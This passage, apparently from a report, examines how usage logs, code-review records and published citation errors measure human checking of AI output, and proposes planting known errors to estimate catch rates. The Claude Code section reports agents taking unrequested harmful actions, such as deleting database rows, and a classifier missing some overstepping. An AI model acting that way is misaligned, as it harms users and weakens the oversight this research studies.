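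The timing of suggestions can affect how often they are accepted. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) logged nine experienced developers in three phases of at least two weeks each. The developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions when these appeared after every keystroke, 15.4% with a fixed delay of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, and 18.6% with a delay that adapted to their recent behaviour. Some of the increase may come from growing familiarity with the tool, because the phases ran one after another. Still, an analyst who saw only the acceptance rate could have concluded that the developers had become much less critical, when the main change was that fewer suggestions interrupted their typing.

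Al Awad and colleagues also found that people sometimes reject suggestions without reading them. In pilot studies, this was consistently the case for rejections within 0.3 seconds, which made up 8.7% of rejections when there was no delay and 0.4% with the adaptive delay. Counting every logged rejection as a caught error will therefore overstate checking, especially for the most intrusive tools.

Habit also affects whether developers accept suggestions. Jiang and colleagues studied about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. They trained a small model to predict, before a suggestion appeared, whether the developer would accept it. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, the model was right 92% of the time. It had no measure of whether the code was correct. Its two most useful inputs were the version of the editing software and the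 share of suggestions the developer had accepted in the past.

Differences in acceptance rates between people or teams are weak evidence of differences in checking when so much of the variation follows from past habit and software version. The developers may still have been reading the code. The software version roughly indicated which AI model produced the code, so it may have carried some information about quality, and a developer whose work suits the tool has good reason to keep accepting.

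### What Claude Code's logs show

The largest published record of people approving an AI system's actions comes from Claude Code. Until August 2026, it asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. People may have become less careful, but a better agent or a different mix of users and commands could also explain the increase.

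Both percentages leave out the actions that users never saw a request for. Anthropic reports several ways in which users had avoided the requests:

- 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.
- 62% of users had used that mode at some point or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, because such a program can itself run almost any command.

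If every session involved the same number of actions, the 25% alone would mean that permission requests could cover at most 75% of actions, even if users carefully read every request. The rules lower that limit further and also affect the approval rate. A narrow rule for harmless commands leaves users with a riskier set of requests, more of which they should refuse, while a broad rule hides dangerous commands along with the safe ones.

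#### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

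Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in when needed instead of approving each action. That may be right, but interruptions could also increase without users paying more attention. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it when the agent asks for approval. With automatic approval, the user can only stop the same command by interrupting, so some objections that would have been logged as refusals will be logged as interruptions. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and these would need more intervention.

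An interruption also doesn't always mean that the user caught an error. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help, and in 5% they had changed the requirements. If these shares hold at every level of experience, interruptions to add context or correct something rose with experience from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. Even these are not all caught errors, because a user may add information that the agent could not have known.

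The two groups also contain different people. The data covers only users who signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the results appeared in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. An analyst would have to follow the same users over time to find out whether experience changes their habits.

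People also seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. In data from other companies' software built on Claude, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. A model estimated these shares from the text around each action. Anthropic treats them as upper limits because the model sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Being involved in a task is also a much looser standard than checking an action.

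### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic argues that an approval rate as high as 97% suggests many users are clicking by reflex, though it accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Willison agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real". They may well be right, but the approval rate alone cannot show it, because users who checked every request would also approve the safe ones.

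Let s be the share of requests that deserve refusal. Let d be the share of those that the user refuses, and f the share of acceptable requests that the user also refuses. Then:

refusal rate = s × d + (1 − s) × f

If 3% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reader refuses all of those and no others (d = 100%, f = 0), and so approves 97%. Someone who reads nothing and refuses 3% of requests at random (d = f = 3%) also approves 97%. The log shows the same approval rate for both users, although the first stops every bad request and the second lets 97% of them through.

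Knowing how many requests deserve refusal narrows the possibilities, as in the comparison of override rates with error rates described earlier. The table shows what 30 refusals in 1,000 requests could mean:

| Requests that deserve refusal | Most that the user can have stopped | Number stopped if refusals are random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (100%) | 0.15 (3%) |
| 30 | 30 (100%) | 0.9 (3%) |
| 100 | 30 (30%) | 3 (3%) |
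| 300 | 30 (10%) | 9 (3%) |

A 97% approval rate is good evidence of poor checking if the agent often proposes bad commands, but almost no evidence either way if bad commands are rare.

Dangerous commands may well be rare. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action, blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary Claude Code actions from the company's employees. Anthropic treats these blocks as false alarms. The figure is only a rough guide to s, because employees differ from other users, and the classifier missed 17% of a separate set of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions. People can also have good reasons to refuse a safe command, for example because it won't help with the task. But if only about one request in 200 is dangerous, a reader who refused every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.5%, and a user who approves 97% is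 refusing more often than safety requires.

#### Why users reject more plans

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

Plans also give people more to object to. Suppose a plan contains 16 decisions, and the user objects to each with the same 3% probability as to a single command. If the objections are independent, the user will reject 1 − 0.97^16, or about 39%, of such plans without examining any decision more closely. Real plans vary in length, and people probably do read them more carefully, since a plan arrives at a natural pause in the work. Rejecting a plan is also a common way to ask for a revision. The difference between 39% and 3% still shows that users don't simply click "yes" to everything.

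#### What would settle it

Measuring d requires knowing which requests deserved refusal. An expert could label a random sample without seeing the users' decisions, and an analyst could then compare how often users refused bad requests with how often they refused acceptable ones. If the two rates are equal, the users' decisions did not depend on danger. The sample must be large when bad requests are rare. If one request in 200 is bad, a sample of 2,000 would contain only about ten bad requests.

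An easier test is to group requests by how much damage they could do. Users who read the requests should refuse to delete a database more often than they refuse to list a folder, and should take longer to decide. If refusal rates and decision times are the same across the groups, few people are reading. If both rise with the potential damage, people are at least noticing the type of command, though they may still miss a wrong folder name in it. The most direct method is to insert bad requests on purpose. When Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, the result was much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97%.

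### When the software stops asking

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set another default. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions that could do harm and blocks those it classifies as risky. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps.

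This removes most of the record, because the log has no approval, refusal or dwell time when no permission prompt appears. Prompts still appear in some cases, such as after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, but these cases are unusual, so their approval rate can't be compared with the old 97%. If a company reports in 2027 that its staff refuse 20% of permission requests, this may only be because prompts now appear for little except suspicious commands.

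The log then contains mainly the classifier's decisions, which are AI checks rather than human ones. The block rate also depends on the unit counted. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but the rate per action could still be very low because one session can contain hundreds of actions. Some actions never reach the classifier at all. Anthropic lets the agent edit files within the user's project without classifier review because people can inspect those changes later through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. Review records are needed to tell whether people actually do so.

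Logs can still reveal some of the harm that gets through. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%. But users chose the mode themselves, possibly to suit the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of approval. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, which are unlikely to resemble the rest.

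### Testing log signals against deliberately wrong suggestions

Clover was designed to find out which log signals go with careless acceptance. Hutchison and colleagues ran it in a first-year programming course at Temple University and analysed the work of 55 students, who had 60 minutes to solve one standard problem in Java. Some of Clover's suggestions were deliberately wrong for what the student was doing, such as a line that counted down where the program needed to count up. The students did not know this. A student failed what the researchers call an attention check by accepting one of these errors unchanged, and passed by ignoring it or fixing it immediately.

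The researchers measured each relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the students in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab tended to fail a larger share of attention checks, with a correlation of 0.73. The correlation for average dwell time was −0.26, so students who waited longer tended to fail slightly less often.

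The 0.73 correlation is weaker support than it looks for using acceptance rates to find people who don't check. Failing an attention check is itself an acceptance, so part of the correlation is built in. If all 55 students had ignored whether the code was right and differed only in how readily they pressed Tab, those who pressed it most would still have failed most often.

The difference between a user's acceptance rates for correct and wrong suggestions is a better measure of checking than either rate alone. Suppose Ana accepts 60% of correct suggestions and 60% of wrong ones, Ben accepts 60% and 10%, and Cal accepts 5% and 5%. Cal passes 95% of the attention checks by rejecting wrong suggestions, and Ben passes 90%, but only Ben's decisions depend on whether the suggestion is right. The difference is 50 percentage points for Ben and zero for Ana and Cal.

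Hutchison and colleagues don't report what share of the attention checks students failed overall, so the study gives no catch rate for the class. The correlations don't show whether a typical student accepted a tenth of the wrong suggestions or most of them.

Dwell time does not have the same built-in link, but its correlation of −0.26 is weak. With 55 students, that is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the students' ranks. Students averaged 12.2 seconds per suggestion, with individual averages from 1.7 to 39.1 seconds. Dwell time is also ambiguous, and the researchers suggest one reason is that an experienced student may recognise a bad suggestion at once, while a beginner may stare at it without understanding it. Students with longer dwell times also did slightly worse on the task (−0.17).

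A student who fails an attention check may still fix the error later. Students who ran their program more often tended to have shorter dwell times (−0.47) and to fail more attention checks, but they passed somewhat more of the tests on the finished program (0.26). Some may have accepted lines quickly and relied on running the code to expose mistakes. A log that ends at acceptance omits those runs, so these students will look careless.

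The study covers one class and one problem, in a course that normally forbids generative AI, but it shows how to validate a usage log. The researchers knew which suggestions were wrong, so they could test whether a signal changed with correctness. A commercial tool's logs alone are not enough for that test.

### Checks that happen outside the tool

Chatbot logs contain the text of the conversation, so researchers can look for messages in which the user questions an answer. For the *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with several exchanges from one week in January 2026. A model recorded which of 11 behaviours appeared in each conversation. In 8.7% of the conversations, the user checked facts or claims that mattered.

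About one conversation in eight produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, meaning a finished product such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations but questioned the results less:

| Behaviour | With an artifact | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Refines the work over several exchanges | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| States the goal clearly | 64% | 49.3% |
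| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questions the AI's reasoning | 13% | 16.2% |
| Notices missing context | 15.8% | 21% |

Across the whole sample, users who refined the work over several exchanges were far more likely to question the AI's reasoning than those who didn't (17.9% against 3.2%). Refinement is more common in conversations with artifacts, which makes the lower rates of questioning there more surprising.

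The usage logs still don't show that people check finished products less. A polished document may discourage scrutiny, but facts also matter less when someone is designing a web page than when they are asking about a medicine. People may also check a program by running it elsewhere, or show a draft to a colleague. Anthropic mentions all these explanations, but we can't tell from the log which are right.

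Every usage log misses checks that people make outside the logged product. In interviews that Anthropic published in September 2026 as *How people check Claude's work*, 51% of 129 participants described checking output against something outside the conversation, including source documents, tests, other people and other AI systems. This figure is self-reported, and it can't be generalized to the public because the participants had signed up for courses on using AI well and most of those surveyed used it daily. But it suggests that many checks, including some of the most thorough, never appear in the chat log.

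The 8.7% is also a share of conversations, so a conversation counts even if the user checked only one of its 50 factual claims. The index therefore overstates the share of claims that users check in this respect but understates it in another, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Anthropic checked some of its model's labels for the Claude Code sessions mentioned earlier against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This is a sensible test of whether the labels describe the sessions correctly, but it doesn't cover what happened outside them, and Anthropic notes that it cannot see whether people later used the code or threw it away.

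### From a log to an estimate

An organisation can allow for these problems by using the log to sort outputs into groups, then finding out how many outputs in each group people checked.

#### Log the right events

Each output needs an identifier that stays with it until someone uses or discards it. The log should record when the output appeared, its length, and what the user did first and when. It should also record later edits, sources opened, tests run, and whether a person or the agent ran the tests. Actions that the software approved without asking the user should be logged in a separate category, because leaving them out makes coverage look higher than it is.

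#### Validate on a subsample

Suppose a firm wants to know how many of its AI outputs staff compare with a source or test before use. It sorts the outputs into three groups and picks 100 at random from each. For these 300, it combines screen recordings with a short interview on the day the person used the output, so that it also counts checks made in books or with colleagues.

| What the log shows | Share of outputs | Checked, out of 100 sampled | Contribution to coverage |
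|---|---|---|---|
| Source opened or test run before use | 25% | 90 | 22.5% |
| No visible check, but enough time to read the output | 30% | 50 | 15% |
| Accepted too fast to read | 45% | 5 | 2.3% |

Coverage is the sum of the last column, about 40%. The first group falls short of 100 because some people opened a source and closed it without reading. The five in the last group accepted the output immediately and checked it later. An analyst using only the log would have reported 25% by counting only visible checks, or 55% by counting everything the user had time to read.

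#### Report a range

The estimate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the firm should report coverage of 36% to 44%. A simple random sample of 300 outputs would have had a margin of 5 to 6 points. Sorting by the log narrows the margin because the groups differ so much. The firm should publish the 25% visible in the log next to the estimate, so that readers can see how much depends on the subsample.

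To use the escape formula, the firm still needs coverage of the *wrong* outputs. Unlike recordings, a log includes every output, so when an error comes to light weeks later, the firm can look up how long the user spent on that output and whether they opened a source. It can do the same for wrong outputs that staff rejected. With enough of both, it can estimate whether people check wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

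As with survey answers, the firm must repeat the validation whenever the software changes. It should also avoid using the signals to judge individual staff. If managers reward long dwell times, people can leave the window open, and the share of outputs in the second group that anyone has checked will drop without any change in the log.

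## Using review records and published mistakes as evidence of checking

Outsiders can rarely see a company's usage logs, but some evidence of checking is public. Open-source software projects publish their discussions of proposed changes, so outsiders can count how often someone commented on AI-written code before the project used it. Courts and journalists also expose AI errors that reached a judge or a reader. Some of these errors are so easy to find that missing them is evidence that nobody checked.

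### Reviews of AI-written code on GitHub

Programmers, and now AI agents, can propose changes to a project's code by editing a separate copy and opening a pull request, which asks the project to merge the changes into the main version. Each request has a web page where other people can read every changed line, comment on it, and approve or reject the request before a maintainer (someone who runs the project) merges it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 75% of projects on GitHub, the largest site for this kind of work, required peer review of every contribution.

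*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) uses AIDev, a public dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests that records whether an agent or a person wrote each one. The researchers kept only projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, which are roughly like bookmarks. Because some bots use accounts that look human, the researchers also removed 1,044 pull requests and more than 1,100 comments that were supposedly written by people.

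Of the 33,596 agent-written requests, 20,621 (61.4%) had no recorded review. AI alone reviewed 7,625 of the other 12,975 (58.8%), people alone reviewed 1,316 (10.1%), and both took part in 4,034 (31.1%). The last three percentages leave out the unreviewed requests, so adding 10.1% and 31.1% would give the false impression that people reviewed 41% of the agents' work. The correct share is:

(1,316 + 4,034) / 33,596 = 15.9%

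This is far below the 82% of respondents in LeadDev's survey who said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code. But the survey and the dataset cover different projects, so the difference does not measure the gap between reported and actual review.

#### The same projects, with human authors

One possible explanation for the 16% figure is that developers neglect code because an AI wrote it. To test this, Duma and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written requests within projects that had both. Each percentage below is a share of all requests in its column.

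| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Review by people and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Review by people only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human review | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared projects, people helped review about 30% of agent-written requests and 31% of human-written ones. The low overall figure comes from the other projects, where only 2,454 of 23,980 agent-written requests (10%) had any human review. In some of these projects, one person may be directing an agent and merging its work without discussing it with anyone.

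In popular projects, 16% of agent-written code has a recorded human review. This is not evidence that AI authorship causes the low rate, since the same projects reviewed human-written code about as rarely. However, Duma and colleagues did not adjust the comparison for the size or complexity of the changes.

Similar review rates also don't mean that people have examined the code equally well. When a person writes code, at least one person knows what is in it before review begins, but the reviewer may be the first person to read code written by an agent, and a request that nobody reviews may go into use without anyone having read it. People were also much less likely to review agent-written requests without AI than human-written ones, and a reviewer who sees an AI's comments first may check only the code that those comments mention.

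#### Comments that are weak evidence of a check

A request counts as having human review if a person left any comment on it, including an instruction to an AI agent. In the shared projects, such instructions made up 26% of people's comments on agent-written requests and 2% of those on human-written ones. A person who sees a failed test can write "Fix the failing test" without reading any code. "This loop skips the last row" is much better evidence that the person checked the code, but both comments count equally.

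Duma and colleagues put all human comments in one category, except for instructions to agents and commands to other automated tools. The category contains detailed criticism, but also "thanks", "done" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). They had tried to separate remarks about the process from evaluations of the code, but the people labelling the comments disagreed too often. Their sorting rules matched hand labels for 96.5% of 800 comments, but this accuracy applies to the broad categories, not to whether a comment evaluates anything.

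"Looks good" has the same weakness as a click on "approve", since a reviewer can give either after reading the code carefully or not at all. Even with these remarks included, agent-written requests in the shared projects had 0.43 comments each in the remaining category (4,164 / 9,616), compared with 0.74 for human-written ones (4,128 / 5,574), although people took part about equally often in both.

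An analyst who wants stronger evidence can count only comments that identify a line or a defect, or that led to a change in the code. This stricter count would miss careful reviews of faultless code, so it is best to report it alongside the full count.

#### Checks that leave no record

Many checks are missing from the review record. Duma and colleagues class a request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer read and approved it, and they warn that a missing record does not prove that nobody looked. The person who started the agent may have read the changes and run the program before opening the request. Colleagues may also have reviewed the changes in a meeting or a chat channel.

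The counts also combine requests that maintainers merged with those they closed or ignored. An unread request that never entered the project did no harm, so an analyst studying errors that escaped review should count only merged requests.

The 16% could therefore overestimate or underestimate coverage. Researchers could improve the estimate by taking a random sample of requests without human review and asking the submitters for evidence of private tests. If 40% could show that they tested the code, and every recorded human review was a real check, coverage would be 16% + 0.4 × 84%, or about 50%. The public record alone is not enough to rule out this threefold difference.

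### Mistakes that a lookup would have caught

AI models sometimes cite court cases or research papers that do not exist. Looking up the citation usually exposes the error within a minute. If an invented case reaches a judge, probably either nobody looked it up or someone found nothing and used it anyway. In February 2026, a US federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 after finding that she had drafted much or all of a brief with AI and "failed to verify the accuracy of the content generated" (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Review records rarely establish this much about a single document.

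Invented sources can get into the databases that people use for checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research services, both added the full text of an invented case after a judge attached it to his 2023 ruling against the lawyers who had cited it. Both services took a few days to remove it. A reliable lookup therefore has to reach the source itself, since a matching title may only come from someone else's mistake.

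A lookup is also a narrow check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, distinguish five kinds of citation error:

- The case does not exist.
- The case name and the reference number belong to different cases.
- The page number is wrong.
- The quotation is not in the case.
- The case does not support the point.

A lookup finds the first two, but someone has to read the case to find the others. A brief without invented citations may still contain the other errors, so it is only weak evidence of careful checking.

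#### Withdrawn and corrected consultancy reports

In May 2026 EY Canada withdrew a study of fraud in customer loyalty programmes after GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined its references. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026) says GPTZero found that 16 of the 27 references were invented. ACS's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors* puts the figure at more than 70%, but that includes references that were wrong but not invented.

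One of the invented sources EY cited, a McKinsey report, had appeared in a blog post six months earlier. EY's authors or their AI tool may have copied it from there, so an invented reference does not always mean that the author's own AI made it up. Either way, the citation suggests that nobody at EY tried to open the report.

ACS also reports that Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government in 2025 for a report containing invented references and quotations. GPTZero found that only five of the 45 citations in an October 2025 KPMG report were accurate, according to OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026). GPTZero also found invented citations in four reports from PwC's Middle East business, according to OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026).

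These cases show that firms with plenty of money and staff can publish references that nobody looked up. They do not show how often this happens, because GPTZero chose which reports to examine and has a commercial reason to publicise the bad ones. The six faulty reports would be half of the total if GPTZero examined 12 reports, but 0.5% if it examined 1,200.

### Why a count of court cases is not a rate

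The best-known count of invented legal citations is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A case normally qualifies only if a court decision finds or implies that someone relied on material invented by AI. Charlotin notes that the full number of fake citations must be larger.

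An invented citation has to pass through several stages before it enters such a database. Let F be the number of filings, p the share that contain an invented citation, and k the share of those that someone notices and a court then discusses in a decision the database finds. Then:

recorded cases = F × p × k

The filer's checking affects p, but the database gives only the product. A UNC Law Library author makes the same point about k, that we see only the cases where someone was caught and the court reported it.

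The number of recorded cases varies by database. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had marked 889 and Westlaw 797. About two thirds of Charlotin's US cases came from federal courts, although most American cases begin in state courts, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The federal share is probably high because federal records are easier to search, though federal lawyers may be more careless.

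#### The decline in 2026

Robert reports that the database gained 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. It had gained 117 in the fourth by late November, though recent decisions may take time to find. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models, which would lower p without anyone checking more.

That is plausible, but a fall in k could produce the same decline. Suppose the database captured 20% of filings with invented citations in the first quarter and 15% in the third, because judges had become used to invented citations and mentioned them less often. The true number of these filings would have risen from 2,310 to about 2,507 while the recorded number fell.

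Charlotin also told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, since 2,334 cases are few compared with the millions of documents that courts receive. But F includes filings written without AI, and k could be anything from most of the invented citations to very few, so we can't tell from the database whether he is.

#### Who makes the mistakes

In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classes 64 of 100 entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18 as involving lawyers. Lee warns that these figures do not establish comparative rates. People without lawyers may file more of the documents, use AI more often, or face more suspicious opponents, so the figures do not show that they check less. Some entries are also only suspected uses of AI.

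### Rates for research papers

Research papers are easier to study because anyone can get a complete list of those a conference accepted. In January 2026, Goldman reported that GPTZero had found more than 100 invented citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS (*NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem later scanned the accepted papers systematically and found at least two probable inventions in roughly one in 20 of the 2025 NeurIPS papers (*Phantom References*, 2026). Since NeurIPS accepts thousands of papers a year, this implies hundreds of invented references, well above GPTZero's count.

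Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, screened all 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Software extracted about 742,000 references, selected those that mentioned certain conferences or the preprint site arXiv, and searched for their titles. It flagged suspicious references in 2,950 papers. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed at least one invented reference in 295 papers. The share of all papers with an invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. These are minimum figures because the team did not check most references to other kinds of publication.

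Only one in ten of the suspicious papers turned out to contain an invented reference, which shows why the hand check matters. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed that 30 of 464 suspicious references in computing education papers were invented. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, could not match 17% of 5,514 references in 50 AI survey papers, but attributed 78.5% of these failures to software garbling the text. Only 48 references, 0.9% of the total, looked like pure inventions. Quoting 17% as the rate of invented citations would overstate that rate almost twentyfold.

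#### Two estimates for the same archive

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many references had no matching title before AI chatbots became common, then treated any later increase as invented references. Their data included a random 10% of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research. By August 2025 the increase there had reached 0.27% of references, or about 8,140 invented references in that month.

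CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that a team at Columbia University found only 4,046 fake references in PubMed Central's open-access papers over more than three years. But the team verified about 97 million of 126 million references, so its count leaves out any fakes among the other 29 million. Zhao and colleagues' method includes fakes that nobody has confirmed individually, but it also counts titles that went unmatched for any other reason that has become more common since 2022. The true number probably lies between the two figures, which are very far apart.

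The increase in the rate of invented references is clearer than the rate itself. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the Columbia team found an invented reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

#### What moderators and journals catch

Zhao and colleagues also estimated catch rates, which the court databases cannot provide. They obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and compared them with those accepted. An estimated 78.8% of invented references got through, so moderation stopped about 21%. The moderators do not systematically check references, and they probably rejected many of these papers for other faults.

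Zhao and colleagues traced the published journal versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references. These versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references, so authors, editors and reviewers had removed about 15%. Journals may catch more than this, because the sample leaves out papers they rejected. The figures also can't show whether reviewers looked up the references and missed the invented ones or never looked them up, but the second is much more likely because such errors are easy to find.

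### How to obtain a rate for court filings

A similar study of court filings would have to start with all filings, including those that nobody has complained about:

1. List every brief filed in the US federal courts in one month, using PACER, the courts' own record system, and draw a random sample.
2. Look up every citation. Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database.
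3. Check that the name matches the reference number. Liu and colleagues describe an AI-written citation whose reference number was real but belonged to a different case.
4. Search by hand for every citation that fails, since a typing error or a gap in the database can also cause a failure.
5. Repeat the process for briefs from before 2022. Liu and colleagues found a court discussing a made-up citation as early as 2009, so AI is not responsible for all of them.

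Suppose 40 of 4,000 recent briefs (1%) contain an invented citation, compared with four of 4,000 older ones (0.1%). AI would then account for invented citations in about 0.9% of recent briefs. If a separate survey showed that lawyers and litigants used AI for 30% of those briefs, the escape rate for this error would be about 3% of AI-assisted briefs.

This would still leave out state courts, whose filings are harder to collect. Cost is less of an obstacle for research papers. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about four cents each. At that price, scanning all 17,842 papers in Sakai and colleagues' study would cost around $700, though someone would still have to confirm suspicious references by hand.

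Estimating what share of invented citations lawyers catch also requires knowing how many were in their drafts. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT. The share of citations that were invented fell from around 25% in early versions to 1.2% in a mid-2024 version, then rose to 6.6% in GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced. If the tools lawyers now use invented 5% of citations, and an audit found that 1% of citations in AI-assisted briefs were invented, lawyers would be catching about 80% of the invented ones. If the tools invented only 1.2%, the same audit result would mean lawyers were catching less than 20%.

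## Planting known errors to see how many are caught

Researchers can calculate a catch rate from public records only if they know how many errors there were to catch. In an experiment, they know the exact number because they plant the errors themselves. If reviewers catch 24 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate for those errors is 24%. This measurement doesn't depend on what reviewers say about their habits.

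Software engineers took up the method around 1970. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM. Biologists use a similar method when they release marked fish into a lake and see how many turn up in a later catch. Mills suggested adding known faults to a program before testing. If the testers find half of the added faults, they have probably found about half of the original ones too.

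Airports use the same method to test the staff who search X-ray images of baggage. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that new American scanners would display fictional weapons at random and record how staff responded. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. It also used the results of 1,184 tests in which auditors hid real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of the real items, and a catch rate for planted images one standard deviation higher was associated with about 46% higher odds of finding a real item. However, the planted images were easier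 to catch than the real items, so they worked better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real items would get through.

### How to plant errors

An experiment on AI output needs eight steps:

1. Take the types of error from the AI system's real mistakes. A law firm could collect errors from old AI drafts and plant invented cases, wrong page numbers and misquotations in the same proportions. The collection should come from a thorough recheck, because a list of errors that reviewers noticed leaves out the hardest ones.
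2. Give each plant a severity, using the same classes as for natural errors.
3. Let a computer choose at random which outputs receive a plant, who reviews them and when. A manager who chose by hand might give most of the plants to staff already under suspicion.
4. Keep reviewers from knowing which outputs contain plants. They can know that plants will appear at some point, as airport screeners do.
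5. Log the response: whether the reviewer accepted, refused or corrected the output, how long this took, and which sources or tests they used. Keep counting until the work would have gone to a client, so that a late correction still counts as a catch.
6. Remove every plant before it can do harm.
7. Include harmless control items, which look just as unusual as the plants but are correct. They show how often reviewers reject things for reasons other than an error.
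8. Debrief the reviewers by telling them what the experiment involved and asking why they accepted the plants they missed.

#### Severity

Serious errors are usually rare, so a set of planted errors that matches their natural proportions will include too few of them. Of the invented firm's 500 wrong outputs a month, 50 could do serious harm, so only ten of 100 planted errors would be serious. The firm can instead plant 50 serious errors and 50 ordinary ones, then weight the results by how common each kind is. If staff catch 30 of the serious errors (60%) and ten of the ordinary ones (20%), the overall catch rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%. Without the weights, it would appear to be 40%.

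#### Clues and familiar plants

Reviewers can sometimes tell that an item was planted without spotting the error in it. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their own airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to look for such clues can score well while becoming worse at finding weapons. A law firm would have the same problem if it planted a false citation in an unusual font.

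Plants also become familiar. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught a growing share of plants over four years, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from skill and how much from seeing the same images again. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year.

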